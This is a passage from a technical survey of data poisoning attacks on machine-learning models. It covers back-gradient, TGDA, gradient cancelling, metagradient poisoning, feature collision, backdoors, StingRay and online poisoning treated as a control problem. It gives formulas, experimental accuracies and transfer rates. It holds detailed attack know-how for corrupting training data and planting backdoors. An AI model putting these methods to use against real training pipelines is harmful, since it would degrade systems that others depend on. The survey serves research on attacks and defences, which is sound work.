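$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{d\tilde{x}} = (I - sH_t)\,\frac{d\theta_t}{d\tilde{x}} - s\,M_t,$$

where H_t is the Hessian at step t, M_t is the mixed derivative from the linear formula and I is the identity matrix. Nothing in this equation has to be inverted. In practice the attacker starts from the test loss and works through the steps in reverse order, which avoids carrying a huge matrix forward.

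The attacker needs to know more about the learner to use this formula than to use the one for linear models, because the result also depends on the step size, the number of steps, the order of the samples and the starting parameters.

Back-gradient saves computation by differentiating through only a limited number of training steps. Suppose the original one-parameter learner starts at w = 0 with s = 0.02, and the poison is the careless attacker's point (1, −1). The derivative of w with respect to x̃ is −0.11 after five steps and −0.23 after twenty, compared with −0.24 for a fully trained model. Stopping early therefore underestimates the effect but gives the right direction. In a network, the best direction for changing the poison after a few steps may not be the best one after full training.

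The results on networks were weak. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls the 2017 attacks on networks ineffective because they lowered accuracy by less than 1%. Lu and colleagues describe the back-gradient attack as effective on a subset of 1,000 MNIST images, but when they reran it on the full dataset with 3% poison, it lowered accuracy by 0.37 points on a small network and 0.09 points on a convolutional one. The attack on the convolutional network ran for 2,153 hours (about 90 days) because the method produces poisoned samples one at a time. Lu and colleagues also found that larger training sets were harder to poison even when the poisoned share stayed the same, so success on 1,000 images is poor evidence that an attack will work on a full dataset.

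Some attacks on smaller models still differentiate through training. The 2026 regression attack described earlier, from *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, reinitialises the model in every round and differentiates through a fixed number of training steps.

### Total gradient descent ascent

Lu and colleagues treat poisoning as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower gives the best response. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the learner follows by training on it. Their attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), alternates between the two:

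1. The attacker trains a copy of the network on the clean data. The attacker also trains a second network, the generator, to take a training image and its label and reproduce the image.
2. The generator turns a set of clean images into poisoned ones, which keep their original labels.
3. The attacker adjusts the generator to raise the loss on validation data, using the implicit formula from the linear attacks at the copy's current parameters.
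4. The copy takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned images, and the attacker returns to step 2.

At the end, a new network is trained from scratch on the clean data and the final poison. An iterative solver handles the inverse Hessian, as it did for Koh and Liang's influence functions. The formula isn't guaranteed to hold while the parameters are still changing, but the repeated training steps keep the copy roughly up to date with the poison. On the small network, the attack did 1.50 points of damage with these steps and 0.02 points without them.

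The generator makes the attack much faster because the attacker adjusts only one set of parameters, however many poisoned images there are. Against the convolutional network, TGDA took 75 hours, compared with 2,153 hours for back-gradient.

The MNIST experiments added 1,260 poison images to 42,000 clean training images, an addition of 3%, so η was about 2.9%. Accuracy fell from 92.35% to 89.56% for logistic regression, from 98.04% to 96.54% for the small network, and from 99.13% to 98.02% for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the same proportion of poison lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network, from 94.95% to 89.41%.

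Lu and colleagues concluded that networks are generally more robust than logistic regression and that the convolutional network is the most robust of the three models. They said they would have liked accuracy to fall by far more than the poisoned share of the training data, as appears possible in simpler settings, but on MNIST it fell by less than that share.

### Gradient cancelling: choosing a bad network first

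A year later Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked whether those small drops in accuracy came from weak attacks or from a real barrier. They compared poisoning with overwriting the network's parameters directly. Changing the convolutional network's parameters by half their size in a harmful direction lowered its accuracy by almost 25 points. TGDA had moved the parameters further, by 74%, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Much less accurate networks therefore exist close to the clean one, and the difficulty is getting training to end at one of them.

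Their attack, gradient cancelling, extends the KKT attack to networks. The decoy is a bad network that the attacker produces by overwriting parameters. Let g be the average gradient of the clean data at that network. Starting from randomly chosen clean images, the attacker adjusts the pixels to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|\, g + \varepsilon\, g_P \,\big\|^2,$$

where g_P is the average gradient of the poisoned images and ε is their number divided by the number of clean ones. If the sum reaches zero, a learner that arrives at the bad network has no reason to leave. The attacker never simulates any training, which makes the method much simpler than TGDA. But as the tiny network showed at a = b = 0, a zero gradient does not guarantee that training will get there. Lu and colleagues therefore measured the damage by retraining from scratch.

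They also derived a minimum amount of poison for each bad model. In logistic regression with two classes, multiply the target parameters w by the clean gradient g and add up the products. If the sum is positive, the poison has to offset it, and each poisoned sample can contribute at most about 0.28, whatever its input. The attacker therefore needs

$$\varepsilon \;\geq\; \tau = \frac{\langle w, g\rangle}{0.28}.$$

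In an example from Lu and colleagues with three training points, the target model makes the same predictions as the clean model, but more confidently, because its parameters are twice as large. An attacker needs poison equal to 67% of the clean data to make the learner reach that target. Bad models that are less confident are easier to reach. When Lu and colleagues halved the parameters of their target for MNIST logistic regression, 3% poison lowered accuracy by 44 points instead of 23, although both targets were equally inaccurate.

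For networks, a similar condition on the last layer is necessary but not sufficient for poison to make training reach a given set of parameters. The target ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 was 21.69 points less accurate than the clean one, and reaching it provably requires poison equal to roughly a third of the clean data. An attacker with 3% cannot reach those parameters, but aiming for them still lowered accuracy by 13.73 points. The threshold applies only to that set of parameters, so it doesn't limit the damage an attacker could do by aiming for others.

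The table compares the attacks on MNIST, all with 3% poison. For the last row, Lu and colleagues clipped the poisoned pixels to the range of the clean images.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Small network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.35% | 98.04% | 99.13% |
| Back-gradient | 89.82% | 97.67% | 99.02% |
| TGDA | 89.56% | 96.54% | 98.02% |
| Gradient cancelling | 69.38% | 91.94% | 89.58% |
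| Gradient cancelling, clipped | 81.07% | 94.79% | 93.26% |

Clipping removed between 39% and 51% of the damage, but it also made the poison harder to filter out. Sever, a defence that discards the samples with the most unusual gradients, reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 9.55 points to 5.55 without clipping, and from 5.87 to 4.36 with it.

### Metagradient descent: differentiating through the whole run

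Engstrom and colleagues returned to the idea behind back-gradient but differentiated through the entire training run. Let s_t be the state of training after step t, meaning the parameters and anything else the optimiser keeps track of, and let h_t be the rule that produces the next state. The metagradient is then a sum over all T steps:

$$\frac{dL}{d\tilde{x}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, \tilde{x})}{\partial \tilde{x}}.$$

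The first factor is the effect of the state after one training step on the final test loss, and the second is the sample's direct effect on that step. The calculation is exact for the given run and doesn't assume that training reaches a minimum.

Memory had been the main obstacle, because the calculation runs from the last step to the first and needs the state at every step, and storing all of them takes too much space for a large network. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and recreates the others by repeating parts of the training. It divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, then divides the last segment in the same way and works backwards through the others. For a run of 1,024 steps with k = 2, it stores at most 20 states at a time and does the equivalent of 11 training runs. With k = 32, it stores up to 64 states but does the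 equivalent of only 3 runs. The repeated parts must match the original exactly, so the attacker fixes the random seed within each simulated run.

### Why the learner had to be smoother

An exact metagradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, the values were often infinite. The factor (I − sH_t) in the back-gradient formula may explain why. In the one-parameter example it was 0.78, so the effects of early steps faded. Where a network's loss curves downwards, the factor can be greater than 1. If it were 1.1 for 1,000 steps, the effect of the first step would grow by a factor of about 10^41, which is more than the usual 32-bit number format can hold.

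Even a finite metagradient doesn't help if a tiny change to the poison greatly changes its direction. A gradient step reliably improves the result only if the gradient changes slowly along the way, a property called smoothness. Engstrom and colleagues call this property *metasmoothness* when the function includes a whole training run, from training data to trained model.

They measure it with three training runs. The first uses the original data, the second shifts the data slightly in a random direction v, and the third shifts the data by the same amount again. If training is smooth, each parameter should keep moving the same way. The score is

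$$\hat{S} = \sum_i \frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}\;\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_i)\;\mathrm{sign}(\Delta'_i),$$

where Δ_i is the change in parameter i between the first two runs, Δ′_i is its change between the last two, and d_i is the size of its change from the first run to the third. The score lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a model has two parameters, one going from 0 to 1 to 2 and the other from 0 to 1 to 0.5. The first keeps its direction and has a weight of 0.8, while the second turns back and has a weight of 0.2, so the score is 0.6.

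Standard training of a small image network on CIFAR-10 was not metasmooth. Engstrom and colleagues tried several changes and kept those that raised the metasmoothness score. Widening the layers helped, and so did placing batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values across a batch of images, before each nonlinear function. For the poisoning experiment, they also divided the network's final output by 10 and replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, and a slight change to an image can change which value is largest. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones, and metagradients raised the loss more for learners with higher scores.

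A real attacker cannot redesign the network under attack. The design changes make the poison easier to compute, and the same poison also lowered the performance of an unmodified learner by about 10 points.

### The CIFAR-10 result

Engstrom and colleagues trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, used 10,000 to measure the damage during the attack, and tested on another 10,000 that the attacker never used. The attacker could replace 1,000 training images, so η was 2.5%, and started from the unmodified images. In each round, the attacker trained a new network from random starting parameters on reshuffled data, then moved each value of the poisoned samples a small step in the direction given by the metagradient. The attacker set any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest valid value.

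Test accuracy fell from 92.4% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the clean data, and the error nearly tripled. Because every round used a new seed, the attacker didn't need to know the starting parameters or the sample order of the run under attack. The attacker did need the training settings to simulate each run.

In the same experiment, gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Lu and colleagues had reported that it lowered accuracy by 13.73 points on CIFAR-10, almost as much as the new attack did. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to their requirement that every poisoned sample be a valid image, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The requirement is reasonable because a learner that reads ordinary image files would never receive values outside that range.

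Clipping may not fully explain the gap. On MNIST, it removed about half of gradient cancelling's damage, while the gap on CIFAR-10 is more than 90%. Clipping may matter more for colour photographs, but the training also differed. Lu and colleagues trained until the loss stopped falling, while Engstrom and colleagues trained for 12 passes over the data. The newer figure for gradient cancelling also comes from the developers of a competing attack, who may have tuned it less carefully than their own. Replacing images instead of adding them is unlikely to explain much of the gap, since on MNIST it changed the damage to the convolutional network only from 9.55 to 9.62 points.

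The metagradient attack adjusted each image's label along with its pixels, and the label could be any set of probabilities over the ten classes, such as 60% cat and 40% truck. In TGDA and the original gradient cancelling experiments, the images kept their labels. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the freedom to choose labels, which an attacker who can only upload pictures for someone else to label would not have.

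### Whether networks naturally resist poisoning

Before the metagradient attack, neural networks seemed fairly resistant to poisoning even without defences. Back-gradient had barely affected a full-size dataset, networks had tolerated huge numbers of flipped labels, and the strongest attack on a convolutional network for MNIST in 2022 had lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Engstrom and colleagues describe a general impression that standard training was quite robust to malicious data. But each result measured one attack on one learner, and a small drop could mean either that the learner was hard to damage or that the attacker had optimised badly. The developers of the PDF detector had once confused these two explanations.

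Lu and colleagues had already concluded from their 2023 results that earlier attacks were "under-optimized". On the same MNIST models and with the same budget, gradient cancelling did several times as much damage as TGDA. Even with clipped pixels, it reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by 5.87 points, compared with 1.11 for TGDA. The convolutional network had seemed more robust than the small one under TGDA, but it lost more accuracy than the small one under gradient cancelling, with or without clipping. Its apparent robustness was therefore probably not a property of the architecture itself.

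Measuring damage in percentage points also made neural networks look safer. TGDA raised the error rate of logistic regression by 2.79 points, from 7.65% to 10.44%, and that of the convolutional network by only 1.11 points, from 0.87% to 1.98%. But the convolutional network's error rate more than doubled, while that of logistic regression rose by about a third. Ranking the two by relative increase in errors would have made the convolutional network the more vulnerable one in 2022.

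This doesn't show that networks are as easy to poison as linear models. On MNIST, gradient cancelling lowered the accuracy of logistic regression more than that of either network. That comparison favours the attack on the linear model, because a zero gradient determines where logistic regression ends up but not where a network does. The metagradient result avoids this problem, but it covers one small dataset and a learner that trained on every sample without a filter, and it includes no linear model for comparison. Its 14 points are only a lower limit on the worst case for that learner.

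## Experiments that vary what the attacker knows of the training procedure

Most of the attackers described so far computed their poison against the same learner they were attacking. To measure how much that knowledge helps, researchers compute poison against one learner, A, and then train a different learner, B, on it. The poison usually does less damage to B than to A. The attacker may have prepared for the wrong learner, or B may be harder to poison even for someone who knows everything about it. To separate these explanations, researchers must also compute fresh poison for B. The difference between the damage this poison does to B and the damage A's poison does to B shows how much the attacker loses by not knowing B. Few studies run all of these tests.

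Most of the experiments also involve targeted attacks or backdoors. They measure the success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model gives the attacker's false label to the chosen input. These rates are only indirect evidence about accuracy-degrading attacks, which have to change predictions on a large part of the data.

### The metagradient attack and the random seed

Engstrom and colleagues used a new random seed in every round of their CIFAR-10 attack, so they didn't need to know the learner's seed. They measured each network's accuracy before using its training run to improve the poison, so every accuracy figure comes from a run that the attacker had not yet optimised against. A change to the poison that helps under only one seed is useless in the next round, so only changes that work under many seeds accumulate. The experiment does not measure how much more damage an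 attacker could do by computing poison for one known seed.

The same poison also damaged a network that the attacker had not simulated. When Engstrom and colleagues put it into the training data of a corresponding standard network, which lacked the changes that made the simulated network smoother, accuracy fell 10.2 points, from 92.8% to 82.6%. The smoothed network's accuracy had fallen 14.4 points.

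The two networks were similar, and the attacker knew the clean training images, so this is evidence about small errors in what the attacker believes about the learner. The cause of the four-point gap is also unclear. The standard network may be harder to poison, but testing this would require metagradients for standard training, which are often infinite. For the same reason, even an attacker who knew the standard network exactly might prefer to compute the poison on the smoothed one, so the surrogate here makes up for a weakness in the optimisation rather than a lack of knowledge.

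In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) accidentally measured how randomness in training affects an attack. Their targeted attack, StingRay, slightly alters samples that already have the label the attacker wants for the target, so that they resemble the target. They tried it on 100 CIFAR-10 images with an attacker who knew the network, its settings and all the data, and who tested each attack on a copy of the network before launching it. The attack worked on the copy for 78 images, but on the real network for only 70 of those. For another four images, it failed on the copy but would have worked on the real network. They traced the mismatch to software that processed the samples in an unpredictable order.

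### Optimiser, loss function and regularisation

In the Enron spam experiments, Koh and colleagues computed poison for an SVM with the hinge loss, trained to its exact minimum. They then tested the same poison on a changed learner. In one test, the learner used the logistic loss instead. In another, it made a single pass over the data in small batches (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD), which ends near the minimum but not at it. In both tests, all three of their attacks stayed effective against four of the five filters, but the fifth, which discards points with a high loss, greatly reduced the damage.

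The attacker gets past that filter by choosing points that fit the model they expect the learner to train. If the learner uses a different loss or optimiser, it ends up with a different model, some of the poison no longer fits, and the filter removes it. The same points still pass a filter that measures distance from the class centres, because that filter doesn't depend on a trained model. A wrong guess about the learner therefore weakened the attack only slightly by itself, but much more when the learner also used its own model to screen the data.

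The min-max attack generally transferred best and the influence attack worst, as in the earlier test with much weaker regularisation than the attacker expected. Koh and colleagues suggest that one reason is how the attacks handle the loss filter. The min-max attack keeps the loss of every poisoned point below a fixed, conservative limit. The KKT attack uses a looser limit that it adapts to the data, and the influence attack has no explicit limit and relies on clustering its points. An attacker who leaves a margin can still succeed with a somewhat wrong guess. This doesn't explain the result for weak regularisation, because the learner in that test filtered by distance.

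They also conclude that the attacks don't work by exploiting overfitting, because stronger regularisation should then have weakened them, and it usually raised the test error instead. This may partly explain why the attacks transfer at all, since the details that a model overfits tend to change with the training procedure.

Small mistakes about the algorithm hurt StingRay more. Suciu and colleagues also tried it on Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps that uses a linear SVM. The attacker wants one malicious app to pass as harmless and adds some of its features to harmless apps in the training data. With full knowledge, the attack succeeded in 50% of 1,717 attempts. Even with the right type of model, the rate fell to 35% when the attacker computed the poison on an SVM with default settings, and to 33% on a linear model trained with SGD.

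### Data augmentation

Image classifiers usually train on randomly altered copies of their training images, a practice called data augmentation. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) found that several well-known attacks had never been tested with data augmentation. They rebuilt four published attacks, two targeted and two backdoor, and changed one part of the set-up at a time.

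Feature collision, the simplest of the four, uses the values that a network computes just before its final layer, called features. Let f(x) be the features of image x, x_t the target, and x_b an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants the target to end up in. The attacker finds a poisoned image by solving

$$\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|^2.$$

The first term brings the poisoned image's features close to the target's, the second keeps the image looking like x_b to a person, and the constant β sets the balance between them. When the learner trains on the poisoned image with its ordinary label, it tends to put the target in the same class. The convex polytope attack uses several poisoned images, chosen so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs.

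The hidden-trigger backdoor works like feature collision, but with an image containing the trigger in place of the target. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts images to make their real content harder to classify and then adds the trigger, so the network learns to rely on it.

The table gives success rates over 100 trials, with standard errors of up to about 5 points.

| Attack | Original setting | Augmentation and SGD | ResNet-18, poison computed for it | Architecture unknown to the attacker |
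|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 16% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 2% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 86% |

Random flips and crops, together with normalised pixel values and SGD, weakened every attack. (For the convex polytope attack, the paper's main text gives about 19% instead of 12%.) The attacks weakened because the learner was harder to poison, not because the attacker lacked knowledge of it. In the first three attacks, the attacker computed the poison on the network under attack after it had trained with augmentation.

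Augmentation and SGD also raised the accuracy of the network used for feature collision from 74% to 86%, and that of ResNet-18 from 87% to 95%. The attacks' original success rates may partly reflect how poorly the networks had been trained. The clean-label backdoor probably failed because its trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in one corner, which flips and crops can move or cut off.

Augmentation does not always stop an attacker who plans for it. Engstrom and colleagues included random flips and shifts of up to two pixels in the training they simulated, and their poison still worked. They also let the attacker choose the labels, which the four attacks above do not allow.

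Schwarzschild and colleagues say that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam, another common optimiser. They tried two attacks with both optimisers, and their figures support this claim for only one. With data augmentation, switching from Adam to SGD lowered the success rate of the convex polytope attack from 37% to 12%. The success rate of feature collision rose from 42% to 51%, which could be chance.

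### Architecture

The hidden-trigger backdoor is one of the few attacks with all the tests needed to separate the effect of not knowing the learner from the effect of the learner being harder to attack. It succeeded 69% of the time on a variant of AlexNet, an older image network. On ResNet-18 it succeeded 18% of the time when the attacker computed the poison for ResNet-18, and 2% when the attacker used the poison computed for AlexNet. Of the 67-point fall, 51 points came from the harder learner and 16 from not knowing it. Feature collision failed on ResNet-18 whether or not the attacker knew the learner.

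Attack success falls more steeply on a standard benchmark that Schwarzschild and colleagues built. The attacker has a pre-trained ResNet-18. The learner keeps the pre-trained part of its network fixed and trains only a new final layer, on 2,500 images of which 25 are poisoned. Bullseye Polytope, a successor to the convex polytope attack, was presented as transferring better than earlier attacks. It succeeds 85% of the time if the learner uses the attacker's own network, but the same poison succeeds 8.5% of the time if the learner uses one of two other architectures. On a second dataset, TinyImageNet, the rate falls from 100% to 10.5%.

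Knowing the architecture was not enough either. In another benchmark test, the learner trained a network from scratch on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 500 of them poisoned. When the learner used a ResNet-18 like the attacker's, feature collision and the convex polytope attack never succeeded, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 3% of trials. These attacks place the poison near the target in the feature space of one particular trained network. A network trained from scratch learns different features, so the poison may no longer be near the target. Training from scratch doesn't always remove the threat, however, since Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 44% of 25 such trials on TinyImageNet.

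Witches' Brew, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2020, did much better on CIFAR-10. Its method, gradient matching, alters the poisoned images so that training on them changes the parameters in roughly the same direction as training on the target with the false label would. The poison therefore doesn't have to be close to the target in one network's feature space. In the benchmark, it succeeded 45% of the time on newly trained ResNet-18s, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. The attacker didn't need the learner's weights, but the attack succeeded much less often when the attacker had the wrong architecture. Some of that drop may again come from differences in how hard the networks are to poison, since the benchmark did not include poison computed for MobileNetV2 or VGG11.

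Suciu and colleagues found that knowing less about the architecture barely reduced the attack's success on their image network. StingRay's success rate was 70% with full knowledge, 65% when the attacker's surrogate had one hidden layer fewer than the real network, and 67% when its fully connected layers had half as many neurons. With only 100 targets, these differences are too small to mean much. The surrogates also resembled the real network much more closely than AlexNet resembles ResNet-18.

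The learner was also in a weaker position because it updated a network it had already trained, using small batches in which an eighth, a half or all of the images could be poisoned. The attacker used whichever proportion worked best.

### Features and training data

The attacker may also not know which properties of the data the learner uses. Makers of malware detectors often keep some of these secret, such as reputation scores for files. Suciu and colleagues included this limit in FAIL, a framework that describes attackers by their knowledge of the features, algorithm and instances (the training samples), and by their leverage, which is the part of a sample they can change.

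In the image experiments, the attacker's copies lacked a frame of pixels, so the attacker knew only the middle of each picture. In the malware experiments, the attacker knew only a subset of the detector's 545,333 features, which include permissions, system calls and web addresses. The table shows how often the attacks worked on the real learner.

| What the attacker knew | Image network | Malware detector |
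|---|---|---|
| Everything | 70% | 50% |
| Part of the features | 71% (66% known), 63% (39% known) | 12% (60% known), 3% (20% known) |
| Part of the training data | 68% (70% known) | 27% (10% known) |
| Other data from the same source, alone or mixed in | 69%, 62% | 21%, 29% |

(One of the paper's captions gives 39% and 66% as the shares of the image that were hidden. Frames of six and three pixels around a 32-by-32 image leave those shares visible, so they are more likely the shares known.)

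The 12% limit on attackers with partial knowledge of the features holds only for the malware detector. Hiding pixels made little difference to the attack on the image network. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the outer parts of an image are less specific to it. Neighbouring pixels also carry much of the same information, so a surrogate trained on only the middle of each image can still learn to recognise a dog. An app's permissions and web addresses are less redundant, and a surrogate without most of them was a very inaccurate copy of the real detector.

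The attacker could not notice this. When the attacker knew 20% of the features, the attack on the malware detector succeeded 79% of the time on the surrogate but only 3% of the time on the real detector. With full knowledge, both rates were 50%. The simpler surrogate was easier to fool, so the attack looked most successful to the attackers who knew least.

Lacking the training data hurt the attacker less than lacking the features. An attacker with 8,514 of the detector's own training apps, a tenth of the total, succeeded 27% of the time. With the same number of other apps from a similar source, the success rate was 21%, and with about five times as many it was 29%. An attacker can therefore make up for not having the original data by using more substitute data.

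Suciu and colleagues think StingRay's poison works together with the ordinary samples it was made from, so it is less effective when the learner's data lacks them. They use this to explain why adding 10,000 outside images to the attacker's image data gave a lower success rate (62%) than adding 5,000 (69%), though a difference that small could be due to chance.

An attacker who tests an attack on a surrogate can badly misjudge it if the surrogate's training set is much smaller than the victim's. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the amount of data. The convex polytope attack succeeded every time with 5 poisoned images among 500, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. Over the same increase, the clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 6% to 92%.

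### Poison computed over several learners

An attacker who is unsure which learner it faces can look for poison that works reasonably well on several. In the one-point example, suppose the attacker thinks it equally likely that the learner has no filter and that it discards every point with x above 2. The point (3, −1) gives a test loss of 0.40 without the filter and 0 with it, for an average of 0.20. The point (2, −1) gives 0.18 in both cases. An attacker who knew whether there was a filter could pick the better point each time and average 0.29, so not knowing reduces the average damage by about a third. If the chance of a filter rises above 54%, the attacker does better with (2, −1), which is not the most damaging point against an unfiltered learner but works with or without the filter.

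Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this on real networks by computing the poison over several architectures at once. In the benchmark with a fixed pre-trained network and 250 poisoned images out of 2,500, the success rates were:

| Attack | Learner uses the attacker's network | Learner uses another architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, one network | 93% | 17% |
| Feature collision, several networks | 79% | 69% |
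| Convex polytope, one network | 49% | 5% |
| Convex polytope, several networks | 47% | 37% |

When the attacker crafted the poisoned images against several networks instead of one, feature collision's success rate fell 14 points on the network the attacker knew and rose 52 points on the others. With 50 poisoned images, the gain was smaller, from 7% to 19.5%. An image that is close to the target in the features of several networks probably shares something with it that other networks also detect, while a match in one network may depend on that network's peculiarities. The gain could be smaller if the learner's architecture differs greatly from all of the attacker's.

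MetaPoison, which W. Ronny Huang and colleagues published in 2020, averages over stages of training as well. The attacker simulates a few training steps at a time on many networks, some barely trained and others nearly finished, and searches for poison that pushes all of them towards the false label. This suits an attack on a learner that trains from scratch, because the poison has to keep working as the network changes. The metagradient attack uses a fresh seed in every round for the same purpose, but each of its rounds covers a complete training run.

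### Whether the attacker needs detailed knowledge

How much the attacker needs to know depends first on the goal. Koh and colleagues note that the attackers in two 2017 backdoor studies didn't need to know the model, and that one of them didn't need the training data either. A backdoor adds a new pattern to the data, and almost any capable learner will pick up a pattern that reliably predicts the label. Consistent with this, the clean-label backdoor worked 86% of the time on an architecture other than the one used to compute it. An attacker who wants to lower accuracy by poisoning a small share of the data has to counteract the clean data's effect on the model. Koh and colleagues say their own attacks use knowledge of the model and the training set for this reason.

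Even so, some attackers have degraded accuracy without full knowledge of the learner. The heuristic in *The Hammer and the Nut* needed only data similar to the learner's, though it used up to 20% poison and faced no filter. The metagradient poison of Engstrom and colleagues kept about 70% of its effect on a standard network, but they did not withhold the clean training images or try a very different network. On Enron, assuming the wrong loss function seriously weakened the attack only when the learner filtered by loss. These attackers therefore did not need precise knowledge of the learner, but each still had a good deal of other information.

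For targeted attacks, it is usually most valuable to know how the learner represents its data, which means the list of features in the malware detector and the weights in a pre-trained image network. Attackers without this knowledge often lost most of their success, while not knowing the seed, the size of a layer or part of the training data tended to matter less. This ranking is rough because there is no common scale for measuring knowledge. Hiding 40% of a detector's features, for example, may be a much bigger change than switching its optimiser.

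Targeted attacks also depended heavily on the attacker having the exact target image. When Schwarzschild and colleagues flipped the target image horizontally, the success rate fell from 92% to 7% for feature collision and from 88% to 40% for the convex polytope attack.

The low transfer rates are a poor measure of how well secrecy protects a learner, because most of the attackers in these experiments optimised for one learner and were then tested on another. Feature collision succeeded on unfamiliar architectures 17% of the time when the attacker optimised for one architecture and 69% of the time when the attacker optimised for several, with the same number of poisoned images and no additional knowledge of the learner. As with the early attacks on neural networks, part of the apparent protection came from attackers who had not optimised for an unknown learner.

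## Experiments in which the attacker sees the model while it trains

An attacker who chooses all the poison before training has to predict how the learner will react to it. In a closed-loop attack, the attacker can observe those reactions during training and fit each poisoned sample to the current model. For example, if a shop's recommendation system updates after every purchase, an attacker with an account can check how the recommendations shift before buying the next item.

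### Poisoning a stream as a control problem

A learner that trains on a stream receives one sample at a time, updates its parameters and moves on. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat an attack on such a learner as a control problem, the kind that engineers solve to steer a vehicle. If θ_t are the weights at step t and z_t is the incoming sample, the learner's update is

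$$\theta_{t+1} = f(\theta_t, z_t).$$

At each step the attacker sees z_t and may replace it with another sample, a_t. In the language of control, the model's weights and the incoming sample are the state, and the poisoned sample is the action. Each step has a cost:

$$g = \lambda\, g_{\text{goal}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{change}}(z_t, a_t).$$

The first term measures how far the model is from the attacker's goal, for example its distance from a target model. The second measures how much the attacker changed the sample, and λ balances the two. The attacker tries to minimize the total of both terms over time, with the values at step t multiplied by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less.

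The attacker knows the update rule, the starting weights and every sample so far, but not future samples or their distribution. Because the update involves no randomness, the attacker could compute the current weights without looking at the model. The advantage over a fixed attack therefore comes from seeing the data as they arrive.

A version of the one-point example shows why the attacker should plan ahead. The learner starts at w = 1, receives the clean point (1, 1) at every step and adds 0.1(y − w) to w. The attacker wants w near 0 and can lower each label by some amount u. The attacker's loss at each step is u² plus the square of the updated w, so doing nothing gives a loss of 1 per step. A greedy attacker, who minimises only the current step's loss, lowers each label by about 0.1, because lowering a label by u lowers the updated w by only 0.1u. The model settles at w = 0.91, where the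 attacker's loss is 0.83 per step. An attacker who lowers every label by 0.5 has a loss of 1.15 on the first step, which is worse than doing nothing, but w and the loss per step both gradually fall to 0.5.

### Planning ahead and replanning

The first attack by Zhang and colleagues uses model predictive control, a standard engineering method. At every step, the attacker does the following:

1. The attacker imagines the next h samples by drawing them from the samples seen so far.
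2. An optimisation program finds the changes to those h samples that give the lowest total cost.
3. The attacker makes only the first of these changes.
4. When the next real sample arrives, the attacker plans again.

Replanning keeps a wrong guess about the future from doing much harm, since the attacker acts on each plan for only one step.

The second attack uses a policy, a neural network that takes the model's weights and the incoming sample and produces the poisoned sample. The attacker trains the policy by trial and error on a simulated stream before the attack begins, then uses it without retraining. This method doesn't need a formula for the update rule, so it could also suit an attacker who doesn't know the learner, though the attacker would still need something to train the policy on.

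Zhang and colleagues first tested both attacks on a learner that sorts numbers into two clusters. The numbers came from two bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The learner's cluster centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move these centres to −3 and +3. The table shows the total cost after 500 steps. The clairvoyant attacker knows the entire stream in advance.

| Attacker | Total cost |
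|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy | 3372 |
| Learned policy | 1267 |
| Planning 100 steps ahead | 1265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1256 |

The next experiments were 300-step attacks on ten real data streams, five with logistic regression and five with clustering. On seven streams, the planning attacker could plan 80 steps ahead and matched the clairvoyant attacker. On the other three, computing time limited its plans to 20 steps, and the learned policy did better. The greedy attacker achieved little on any of the ten. The successful attackers made large changes early, and in several logistic regression runs their cumulative cost over roughly the first 50 steps was higher than if they had not attacked.

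These figures don't show how much damage an attacker could do by poisoning a small share of the samples, because the attacker here could alter every sample and the figures measure only the size of the changes.

### What the attacker loses by not knowing the future

In these tests the clairvoyant attacker did only slightly better than the planner. Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker can lose by planning with an estimated distribution of the data. Let ε be the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities, and C_max the highest possible cost of one step. The loss is at most

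$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

As the attacker observes more samples, ε shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so the attacker's ignorance matters less.

The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, the total cost can never exceed 100 C_max, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. For a stream drawn from 100 distinct samples, the theorem guarantees so small an ε (with 95% probability) only after about 1.4 million observations. The attackers in the real-data experiments had seen 1,000 samples beforehand and did nearly as well as the clairvoyant attacker. The experiments are therefore much better evidence that foresight adds little than the theorem is.

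### An attacker who knows the whole stream

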